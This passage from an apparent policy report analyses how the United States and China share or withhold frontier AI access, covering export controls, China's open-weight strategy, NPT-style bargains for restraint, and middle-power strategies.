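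In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that they committed to favoring pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. This is a real concession from governments that might otherwise have regulated American AI companies more tightly, although a new parliament could reverse it.

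On 15 November 2026 a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department lists ten signatories, reported in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), relying on the Financial Times, counted nine including the United States, but the official list is more reliable. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, according to ifeng's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), although some EU members worried that the American rules were too broad and could limit their freedom to regulate.

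The signatories agreed on common definitions of the sensitive technology and critical infrastructure that need protecting. The first includes knowledge and components as well as finished goods, and the second includes ports, power grids and communications networks. They proposed five working groups and called for each country to enforce its own controls more strongly. But as ifeng points out, they did not create a common control list or accept binding export restrictions. On access, Times of Oman reports only that they stressed the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", a phrase that gives an Indian ministry no basis for demanding any use of a frontier model.

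Partners' contributions are more concrete. They help to enforce controls against China, protect supplies that American companies need, and in some cases provide land. Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. American funding has been modest. In *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), Bureaucracy Times describes a $250 million fund that the State Department announced in March and a cargo-checking project starting in Panama with up to $50 million, but it could not establish that the government had spent any of either sum.

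Pax Silica isn't binding, so any member can leave or ignore it. The United States can do so most easily, because it still decides by itself who gets its chips. On the day of the San Francisco signing, BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop countries under American export restrictions from using advanced chips remotely through data centres in third countries. It also added licence requirements for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule may well be sensible, since it addresses the rental problem in the Gulf. But it also means that Washington can change which customers a data-centre owner may serve after the owner has bought American chips.

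### Dependence as a means of coercion

Critics object that Washington can threaten customers who cannot easily leave. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the general theory in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect to whatever is already well connected. A state can use a hub as a weapon if it has legal authority over it and institutions able to exercise that authority. It can then collect information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect," or cut others off from it, the "chokepoint effect." Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. The United States used SWIFT data to trace terrorist finance after 2001, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

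When a foreign ministry uses an American model through an API, its requests pass through the servers of a company that must obey American law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also already has the power to restrict exports. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own chips avoids most of this exposure.

Washington showed in June 2026 that it could use the chokepoint. The Commerce Department made the American developer Anthropic disable its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The 35 countries signed the AI opportunity statement the same month. According to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), the department feared that the models could be compromised and fall into the wrong hands. That is a security motive, and a cutoff is coercion only if it comes with a demand. Still, customers have to plan for the possibility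 that the government will cut off access for other reasons.

Helberg denies that Pax Silica works this way. When India signed in February 2026, he said that the members "say no to weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026). But he has also told Congress, in testimony reported by New India Abroad, that the central question is who will control the industrial foundations of AI and who will be forced to depend on them. If it is dangerous for Americans to depend on Chinese minerals, the only apparent reason for Poles to feel safe depending on American chips is that they trust the United States more.

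The best reply to the critics is that buyers get something valuable on terms they accept. The UAE is getting a scale of compute that no other supplier could have provided in 2025, and no one forced it to sign. A hospital that uses an American model to read scans helps its patients today, even if Washington cuts off access in five years. If the hospital refused to buy, it would avoid that risk only by going without the model from the start. Threats also hurt the seller. Farrell and Newman expect states that fear them to look for ways around the hub, so each threat gives customers a reason to find another supplier.

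This reply is right that most buyers are better off with the deal than without it. It does not show that the terms are fair, because Washington helped make the alternative worse by warning companies away from Huawei's chips. A buyer that accepts the terms in 2025 also hasn't agreed to whatever Washington asks for in 2030, when the buyer's hospitals and ministries run on American systems and leaving is much harder. How much this matters depends on what the buyer can withhold. The UAE can hold back its next investment, but a smaller ally could do little more than stop buying access.

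## China's case for open models and a guarded core

A country that distrusts American suppliers can download a Chinese model and run it on its own machines, where neither Washington nor Beijing can switch it off. Chinese companies have released many of their best models this way, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs on their own servers. The Chinese government presents open release as part of a wider effort to spread the benefits of AI, but it has also begun to decide which technologies should stay in China.

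### What China has promised

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is the fullest statement of the official position. It calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity" and supports cross-border open-source communities, joint laboratories, shared datasets and training programmes. It also proposes helping the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". But most of its clauses say only what "we need to" do or what "we support", and it promises no particular model or sum of money, so it would be hard to accuse China of breaking it. It also limits the open flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources, a term it doesn't define, so a government could endorse every clause and still keep its best systems at home.

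A year later China created an organisation to pursue these aims. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more, including Vietnam and Iran, signed at the end of that month, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By 9 November there were 38 founding members, according to 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). China had just become the first to ratify the agreement, and its foreign ministry was still describing preparations to get the organisation running. Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa have joined. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that the original signatories included no major Western democracy.

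China's most specific promise concerns training. President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If China divided them equally among 100 countries, each would get ten a year. Ten places could matter to a small ministry with no AI staff, but they would hardly help Brazil build a model. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes another plan from the same week, which includes better access to computing power, but China has little to spare.

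Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up about a decade earlier to finance projects in developing countries. The bank mainly offered money, while WAICO mainly offers access to models, which in their view China has already delivered. However, a country can download a Chinese model without joining WAICO, so access gives it no reason to join.

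### Why Chinese companies release their weights

*Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, traces the rise of Chinese open-weight models to late 2022, when American chip controls and the launch of ChatGPT came a month apart and Chinese developers hurried to catch up. Companies also have commercial reasons to release open models. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its policy after DeepSeek released R1. Li Zixuan, a Zhipu director whom Cheung and Wang quote, says that openness makes a company famous and then brings in paying customers for its API. Li adds that Zhipu could not otherwise enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". A bank that won't send its records to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own server.

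Scarce compute is another reason to release models openly, because users can run them on their own chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent as much compute as the United States. Epoch AI's count implies about 14 percent, but on either figure Chinese companies would struggle to serve the world from their own data centres. Open release also attracts outside developers who adapt and improve the models. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for an American congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use.

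Not every Chinese company is convinced by the case for open models. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but sells Qwen 3 Max only through an API. In January 2026, Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba between engineers who wanted to release weights in full and managers who cared more about API revenue. The managers had reason to focus on revenue, as BOFIT (2026), a research institute at Finland's central bank, describes the Chinese AI industry's profitability as weak because its open-model strategy relies largely on future revenue.

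The government has its own reasons to allow open publication. Cheung and Wang argue that published weights let Chinese chipmakers tune their products to a leading model. The weights also give ministries and the armed forces systems they can run offline on classified data. Publication gives away little to the United States. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the compute to run the largest models at a dangerous scale, and that the United States, which has the compute, already has better models. In the earlier example of an American system shared with an ally, leakage to the rival caused most of the loss. China's equivalent loss is small as long as American models are better, so it can accept publishing models without a guaranteed return.

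### What China gets back

The best-documented benefit of releasing open models is wide use. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) reports that developers have published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing AI models, compared with 83,000 derived from Google's models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports nearly one billion downloads of Qwen models. One team can download a model many times, so this is not a count of users, but the figures leave little doubt that Qwen is widely used.

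African developers who build on Chinese models may not stay with them. Munga, who wrote the study for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the example of Sunflower, a multilingual language model from Uganda. Its developer built it on Alibaba's Qwen 3 but used Gemma, Google's open-weight family, for newer work. Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train as Qwen 3, but they need less compute to run and fit on a phone. The developer can also train them on speech, which matters where many people cannot read well. These advantages don't depend on which country leads at the frontier. Munga concludes that African developers choose Chinese models for what they offer, not because they are Chinese, and would use American products if those were competitive.

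One Ugandan model does not represent a whole continent, and the example suits Munga's argument that Washington should compete harder for these developers. Still, it is consistent with how open models work, since a developer who owns the training data and runs the model independently can switch to another one without permission. Closed American models suit this work poorly because the developer needs to retrain the model and put it on phones. The packages in the American AI Exports Program also seem better suited to a ministry with a data centre than to a small team in Uganda.

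The evidence for the other returns is weaker. Wide use of Chinese models does not necessarily create demand for Chinese cloud services and chips, because a foreign developer can run Qwen on Nvidia chips rented from an American company. Huawei also makes too few AI chips to equip many customers abroad. Liang says that Chinese products are "rapidly dismantling" Nvidia's advantage from CUDA, the software that many AI programs rely on, although it still takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. If Liang is right, most of the benefit so far is probably inside China.

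Influence over standards is even more speculative. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them. This seems doubtful, because downloading Qwen does not oblige a developer's government to copy Chinese rules on content or data. Technical habits may spread more easily, because programmers get used to their tools, but the switch from Qwen to Gemma suggests that these habits are not very binding either.

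Diplomatic support is easier to observe, because 38 governments have signed the WAICO agreement. It is less clear whether Chinese models caused them to sign. Chatham House argues that China's bid to lead on AI governance would lack traction without impressive models. That may be true of Brazil or Indonesia, but Russia and Iran had reasons to sign regardless of the models. Use of Chinese models also does not reliably bring support. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen, but in November 2026 Singapore signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration.

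### What the draft export controls would keep at home

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI. They involve large models, agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks), computing clusters and information processing, according to the official announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The commerce ministry explained the exemptions in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). AFP's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) covers the proposed bans, and Nanfengchuang's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), a Chinese magazine article, gives the technical thresholds.

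| Treatment under the draft | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Export banned | Technology for AI that writes and mutates malicious code; models trained on China's "core data"; high-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work |
| Licence required | Technology behind models that took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten; models trained on "important data"; AI-assisted searches for software flaws; some advanced agents |
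| Automatic licence or similar easing | Open-source release of AI technology; Chinese companies' own data centres abroad; joint research using foreign resources; deployment on a company's own cloud abroad |
| Outside the controls | Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers; access to models through an API, app or website; lightweight versions that run on a user's device |

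"Core data" and "important data" are Chinese legal categories for information that bears on national security.

The draft controls would not apply to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. Its 2.8 trillion parameters put it over the threshold, but Moonshot published the weights in July 2026. A successor of the same size would seem to need a licence before Moonshot could publish it. The ministry says it would grant such licences almost automatically, so the requirement may be a formality. Even so, the government would learn of each major release in advance and could delay licences if it changed its mind.

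Closed models would face tighter limits. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, a closed model, also has more than 2 trillion parameters. A bank in Thailand could use it through an API without a licence, but Baidu would need one to install it on the bank's servers. The Biden administration's abandoned rule made a similar distinction between closed and published weights.

The commerce ministry says the changes do not target any particular country and that other major economies have controls too. It says it is worried that hostile groups could obtain tools for writing malicious code and use them against critical infrastructure or military systems. It also says most AI technology would remain freely exportable, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. Ownership also seems to matter. Manus, a start-up that developed its AI agent in China, moved to Singapore in 2025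 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026, and Nanfengchuang sees the case as an important reason for the new controls.

Companies must already register before they export any technology on the draft list, whether by selling it, licensing it for use abroad or coming under foreign control. They must report who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what expected price. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. No final list seems to have appeared by early December, so the proposed bans and licences are not yet in force.

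The ministry also promises WAICO members more convenience and support when they need Chinese technology for capacity building or joint work on rules. This is the closest China has come to openly offering governments easier access in exchange for joining its organisation, though the ministry has not said how much easier access would be. A country that only wants to download Qwen may gain almost nothing by joining.

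### Does China share more than the United States?

China's claim to share advanced AI holds up for downloadable models. In August 2026 Chatham House reported that Kimi K3 ranked third on one index of model performance, behind two Anthropic models that outsiders cannot download. American companies also publish weights, including Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed. Anyone running Kimi K3 on their own machines would have kept it through a cutoff like the American one in June 2026. Most of the credit belongs to the Chinese companies that chose to publish their models, since the state's main contribution was to let them.

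The comparison changes when it includes the computing power needed to run a model. If a user compresses Kimi K3 to half a byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 trillion bytes. An H100 chip has 80 billion bytes of memory, so the user needs at least 18 of them just to hold the model. H100s are American, and Washington can refuse to license their export. Users without chips can rent access from any company that hosts the model, which at least gives them a choice of suppliers. The Zhipu engineer offered reassurance that few people can run the largest models at scale, but that also means few people get the full benefit of them. The United States sells far more compute abroad than China does, and that matters more than free weights to a Gulf state that wants a large data centre.

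China can also withhold future models. A ministry that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep it, but it cannot make Moonshot publish a successor, repair a flaw or send engineers. Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne. But the leaders of Chinese labs told visitors to that month's conference in Shanghai that they had felt no pressure to close their models, Asia Society reports. Some Chinese scholars want stricter rules. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed in May that frontier models should pass a security assessment before open release, and that technology central to national security should in principle stay closed. The October draft is milder because it offers automatic licences for open release.

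How long China stays this open probably depends on how good its models become. If a Chinese model were the best in the world at finding flaws in software, publishing it would give American intelligence agencies that ability, and Beijing would have the same reasons to withhold it that some Americans already give for withholding American models.

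## The case for trading access for restraint

Withholding a dangerous model does not stop another country from building one. A great power worried about this could trade access for restraint by asking the other country to give up a dangerous programme, accept safety rules or help enforce export controls. Such a trade could be in the great power's own interest even if it earned no money. Supporters usually point to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which most of the world agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and expected help with nuclear power in return.

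### When a leader gains by sharing

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) asked when this kind of trade could last without an authority to enforce it. Their model has two states, a leader with AI knowledge *A*<sub>1</sub> and a laggard with less, *A*<sub>2</sub>. The gap between them is *G* = *A*<sub>1</sub> − *A*<sub>2</sub>.

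In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1. Research leads to a discovery with probability *ν* and to an accident or other failure with probability *φ*. Each failure lowers both states' payoffs by *λ*, whoever caused it. The leader then decides how much of its knowledge to share. Shared knowledge carries no risk of failure for the laggard, because the leader has already tested it.

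Each unit of knowledge is worth *α* per period, which the two states split equally if both have it and the leader keeps if only it does. Each new discovery at the frontier has probability *θ* of being "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner gains *τ* in every period and the loser loses *κ*.

The deal works as follows. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one unit of older knowledge, so the gap stays the same. The laggard does no research, and the leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If either state breaks the deal, both race from then on. The deal therefore lasts only if each state expects at least as much from keeping it (*S*) as from breaking it and racing (*R*):

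*S*<sub>1</sub>(*G*) ≥ *R*<sub>1</sub>(*G*) and *S*<sub>2</sub>(*G*) ≥ *R*<sub>2</sub>(*G*)

The laggard gets free knowledge and suffers fewer accidents, but gives up its chance of winning. The leader is sure to win, but has to split the benefits of knowledge it could have kept. As the gap grows, the laggard has less reason to race and the leader has less reason to share. In one of the draft's examples, this leaves a single gap at which both accept:

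| Gap | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Accepts the deal | Shares | Deal |
| 3 or more | Would accept | Prefers not to share | Race |

The example sets *α* at 0.9, *τ* at 1 and *κ* at 4, and each state values the next period at 95 percent of the current one. A leader that withholds one discovery keeps an extra 0.45 in every later period, which is worth 8.55 in total. Losing the race instead of winning it lowers the leader's payoff by 5 in every later period, or 95 in total, measured from when the race ends. The leader discounts the 95 because the race may end far in the future, but even a modest chance of losing makes sharing worthwhile. At a gap of 3, the chance of losing is too small to make sharing worthwhile.

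More generally, Stafford and Trager find that there can be limits *G′* and *G″* on the gap, with the deal lasting only if *G′* ≤ *G* ≤ *G″*. The laggard has to be close enough to worry the leader but far enough behind to doubt that it would win. Such limits exist when discoveries come quickly (high *ν*), few of them are likely to be the breakthrough (low *θ*), ordinary AI knowledge is moderately valuable (*α* in a middle range) and a lot depends on winning (high *τ* + *κ*). Surprisingly, high stakes can help cooperation, because they make the leader more afraid of losing. If *κ* falls from 4 to 1 in the example, the leader no longer fears losing enough to share at any gap.

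If the value of ordinary knowledge, *α*, is at or below a threshold *α*\*, a laggard that is far enough behind does no research. Often it has given up, so the leader shares nothing with it. The leader keeps sharing with a distant laggard only when the laggard would otherwise do research and cause harmful accidents.

Sharing can also make a race worse. If the leader in the example gave one extra unit to a laggard two steps behind, the laggard would then be only one step behind and would prefer to race. A laggard could also do research in secret while still receiving the leader's knowledge. The deal can still hold even if the leader cannot check, because secret research costs money and an accident would expose it. Under other assumptions, the laggard would cheat, and a leader that expects this refuses to share.

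Paying the laggard to stop racing can fail. If only the leader continues research, and it shares money but not knowledge, the gap grows until the laggard can no longer threaten to race. The leader then has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will race while it still can. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that would help both sides fails because one side will later have reason to break it. Sharing knowledge can solve the problem because it keeps the laggard able to resume the race. Payments do work in some versions of the model, including some where sharing knowledge fails.

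API access seems closer to money than to knowledge, since a country that only uses a model doesn't learn how to build one. The safest form of access to give may therefore also do the least to hold the giver to its promise.

The model leaves out war, sabotage and any third state. It also requires the laggard to accept that it will lose, which would be hard for China, the country that best fits that role.

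### What the nuclear bargain achieved

By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Many other countries objected to a permanent division between those with the bomb and those without. Some of these countries were especially important because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that they could build nuclear weapons within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft from 1967 and added guarantees on civilian technology before the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968. Stafford and Trager think this history fits their result, since the superpowers made concessions while several countries were close to a bomb but not too close.

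Under Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. In return, Article IV gives every party the right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The nuclear powers' promises are much vaguer than everyone else's, since the treaty specifies no amount of help and no date for disarmament.

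Article III requires countries without the bomb to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's records with the material actually present, so missing uranium is a warning sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agency now monitors more than 700 facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. For a long time, however, inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared. Iraq was a party to the treaty but ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

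India showed what could happen when suppliers shared technology without these checks. It had never joined the treaty, so its 1974 nuclear test did not violate it. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it described the test as a peaceful explosion. The main suppliers responded by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls, and most of them began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. This made joining more valuable, because countries that stayed out found it harder to get nuclear help. But in 2008, when Washington wanted India as a partner, the group exempted India from its main restriction, although India had kept its weapons and still had not joined the treaty.

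The treaty has 191 parties, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. It is hard to say how much of this restraint was due to shared technology. Germany and Japan also had American protection, which probably mattered more to them than reactors did. The historian Dane Swango argues that the United States was not committed to helping countries that renounced the bomb and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager answer that the promise of help was essential to win over the countries that had to give something up. That seems right about the negotiations, even if Swango is right about American intentions.

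Civilian nuclear help also carried a risk. Several studies find that countries receiving it were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. One of them also finds that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Some may have joined because they did not want the bomb anyway, so this does not prove that the treaty restrained them. Still, the evidence gives a great power good reason to insist on a promise it can verify before it shares technology.

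### Why AI is harder to trade this way

Inspectors can notice missing uranium, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. The line between civilian and military use is also less clear for AI than for nuclear material. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while weapons typically need about 90 percent, so inspectors can learn a lot by measuring enrichment. A model that helps engineers find and repair flaws in a hospital's software can also help an attacker find them. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested offering access to advanced AI to countries that accept stricter regulation or limit military AI. But they warned that this may be difficult to do without spreading dangerous technology if the most powerful systems are general-purpose and easy to copy.

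Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, since inspectors can count them. They may even be easier to control than uranium. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Chips also become outdated quickly, so suppliers can refuse to sell the next generation to a country that breaks its promise.

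Developers need less computing each year to train a model of a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup>. On their assumptions about chip speed, 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform that many operations in about ten months. A promise of restraint would then matter more, because many more countries could break it, but inspectors would find it much harder to check.

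Open-weight models limit how much restraint a great power can ask for, just as they limit the price it can charge. After 1974, a country that refused the nuclear suppliers' conditions had few other places to get a reactor. If a country refuses American conditions on AI, it can download Kimi K3, so it has a better alternative if a deal fails.

### What the current proposals would exchange

Proposals for trading AI access differ in how much they require of other countries and in whether the great powers must also restrain themselves.

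| Proposal | What participants get | What they give | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic benefit sharing | Money, monitored use of strong models, defensive technology, security guarantees | Safety rules, controls on weaponised AI, secure supplies or an end to high-risk projects | Mainly the United States |
| Belfield's allied partnership | Use of jointly funded frontier models, possibly including weights | Money, chips, energy and talent, and perhaps chip controls | The United States, after consulting allies |
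| Scher and colleagues' halt | Supervised use of AI chips and existing models | No large training runs, limits on research, and inspections | The United States and China |

Under strategic benefit sharing, Washington would offer access to AI in exchange for specific commitments. For example, it could give an ally monitored use of a private frontier model if the ally took steps at home to stop weaponised AI from spreading. It could offer narrow defensive systems to a rival that stopped its most dangerous projects and agreed not to steal American model weights. To protect its lead, the United States could offer an older model, limit the model's speed or keep the power to switch it off.

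These precautions also limit what Washington can get in return. A country that gives up its own advanced AI programme will want something that still protects it if Washington breaks its word. Large sacrifices may therefore require the United States to share power as well as benefits, for instance by giving the other country a say in how the United States uses its strongest AI systems, or technology that makes that country stronger. The line between benefits and power is blurry, since a large payment that Washington cannot take back also shifts power. Even so, a great power concerned about relative gains will be most reluctant to make the offers most likely to persuade a rival.

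Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier models together with private companies. The project would be organised like the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies get different levels of access depending on how much money they contribute. The data centres would be in the United States, and the American government would probably make the decisions after consulting its partners. Users in allied countries could reach the models through an API, or licensed organisations there could run copies of the weights. If the project went well, chipmakers could sell it their newest chips first, and other frontier projects would gradually join it. Allies would then give up independent frontier development without a formal ban.

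Countries might have to join a separate Secure Chips Agreement to take part in the partnership. The agreement's members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that followed safety rules and allowed inspections. This comes closest to the nuclear bargain, because a country could earn access by accepting checks and lose it by breaking the rules. Allies would take on a lot of risk in the partnership itself, because they would help pay for data centres on American soil without a formal vote on what happens there. Britain's experience with the atomic bomb after 1945 suggests that contributing to an American project does not guarantee access to the result. Belfield replies that allies could withdraw if they objected, but by then much of their money would already be in American data centres.

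Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could check how the chips were being used. Members could keep using existing models and buy new chips under supervision, but sellers would normally refuse to supply chips to nonmembers. The draft also restricts research that would make training much more efficient, because such advances would soon make the computing limits ineffective.

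The United States and China would give up more than anyone else, which partly answers the complaint that non-proliferation binds only the weak. They would still control the agreement, as each could veto its technical body's decisions. The ban could also catch companies such as Mistral, whose models stay below California's threshold, because the ban's threshold is a hundred times lower. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a halt and suggest starting with measures to build confidence.

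These plans include penalties as well as rewards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a proposal to certify countries that meet international standards and require certified countries to restrict trade in AI products with those that do not. A country might then accept safety rules mainly to avoid losing its existing trade, in which case the great powers would not have to share anything new.

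### What restraint is worth from a country without frontier models

The great powers can object that most countries have little to give up. If Canada promises not to build superintelligence, the United States gains almost nothing, because Canada was not about to build it. Stafford and Trager's model supports this objection, because in it a leader that is far ahead often has no reason to share. The model justifies a deal with China much better than one with Canada.

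A middle power's promise of restraint would matter more if the United States and China had paused too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Canadian or French restraint would then help determine how long the pause lasted, but it makes very little difference while the United States and China are still racing.

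Countries without frontier models can still affect AI development. Some control bottleneck supplies. Others have cheap energy and land for data centres. If their governments let developers escape safety rules, they could become what Belfield calls "compute havens". Countries with large markets can impose rules on the models sold there. Washington evidently cares about this, but its AI opportunity statement commits the signatories to restrain their regulators, which is almost the opposite of what advocates of a safety bargain want.

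This reply shows that other countries' cooperation has value, but not that a great power has to give them access to its best models to get it. According to Belfield, the countries that joined American chip controls against China did so because they shared American concerns and wanted to stay close to Washington. A Baltic state has even less to offer. It could promise never to become a compute haven, but it would need chips to become one, and Washington can already refuse to license them.

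## What middle powers say they should do: bargain, hedge or build

A country without a frontier model can try to improve its position before it asks for access. The most complete plans come from researchers rather than governments. Some want middle powers to bargain with Washington, while others want them to rely on several suppliers instead of one. Another plan, with cost estimates, is for middle powers to build a frontier model together. The choice depends mostly on how reliable the United States will be and how much worse the second-best models will be.

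### Bargaining from inside the American supply chain

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the fullest case for bargaining in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*. Leicht argues that a middle power needs an economic contribution, so that AI companies find it worthwhile to sell there, and strategic leverage, so that a great power has a reason to keep supplying it once governments treat the best models as security assets. A country can benefit from cheap AI for a few years and still end up with neither. Leicht compares this to the hand weavers who did well when machines began to make cheap yarn, shortly before the power loom arrived.

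The proposed solution is for middle powers to control a bottleneck in production. As AI makes intelligence cheap, the other inputs to production become relatively more valuable. The Netherlands and Taiwan already have strong positions in the chip supply chain, and South Korea and Japan are good at robotics. Israel and Singapore have unusual industrial or strategic data. Germany and Japan have factories that could make whatever AI designs.

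Leicht thinks AI multiplies a country's existing strength, which gives the United States a reason to want allies that are already strong. Suppose that AI triples what any factory can produce. If American industry has a capacity of 100, AI raises its output to 300. Adding 40 of German and Japanese capacity brings the alliance's output to 420, which the United States could match alone only if its AI multiplied output by 4.2. In a close race with China, Washington might trade access to its models for that extra capacity. The argument is weaker if AI also makes it easy to build factories at home. Reed (2026), who interviewed Leicht that June, notes that the United States would then have an incentive to rebuild its own industry and cut its allies out.

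Leicht also proposes a more immediate trade. A country would let AI companies, which are short of computing power, build data centres on its territory. In return, they would guarantee in writing that its market will get the same models as the American market. Leicht told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that a country able to get a gigawatt running within one to two years could probably obtain such terms. The company can pay for construction, so the host mainly contributes land, electricity and fast permits. No deal had included this guarantee by June 2026.

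Leicht would rather sign deals with companies than with Washington, because the American government can link a deal to unrelated disputes. In December 2025, for example, American negotiators brought food safety standards into talks over a technology agreement with Britain that covered data centres. But OpenAI then backed out of its part of the British plans, citing energy prices and copyright, and partly withdrew from a project in Norway. Companies may therefore be no more dependable than governments. The better reason to deal with them is that a company with billions of dollars in foreign data centres would lobby Washington to exempt the host country from restrictions.

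The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 is a difficult case for this idea. Leicht says it would not have broken a promise of equal access, because Americans lost the model too. But according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the government's directive barred only foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. A company that could check would have kept serving Americans. Leicht's broader answer is that equal commercial access is meant for ordinary products. For more sensitive models, allies would have to meet American security standards, including limits on ties with China.

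Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published a more confrontational plan in May 2026. Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence, after which the United States might produce 99 percent of the world's output. But it also thinks that China could win the race and that the United States therefore needs help. It proposes that Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan provide that help and insist on continued access to frontier AI and new military technology in return.

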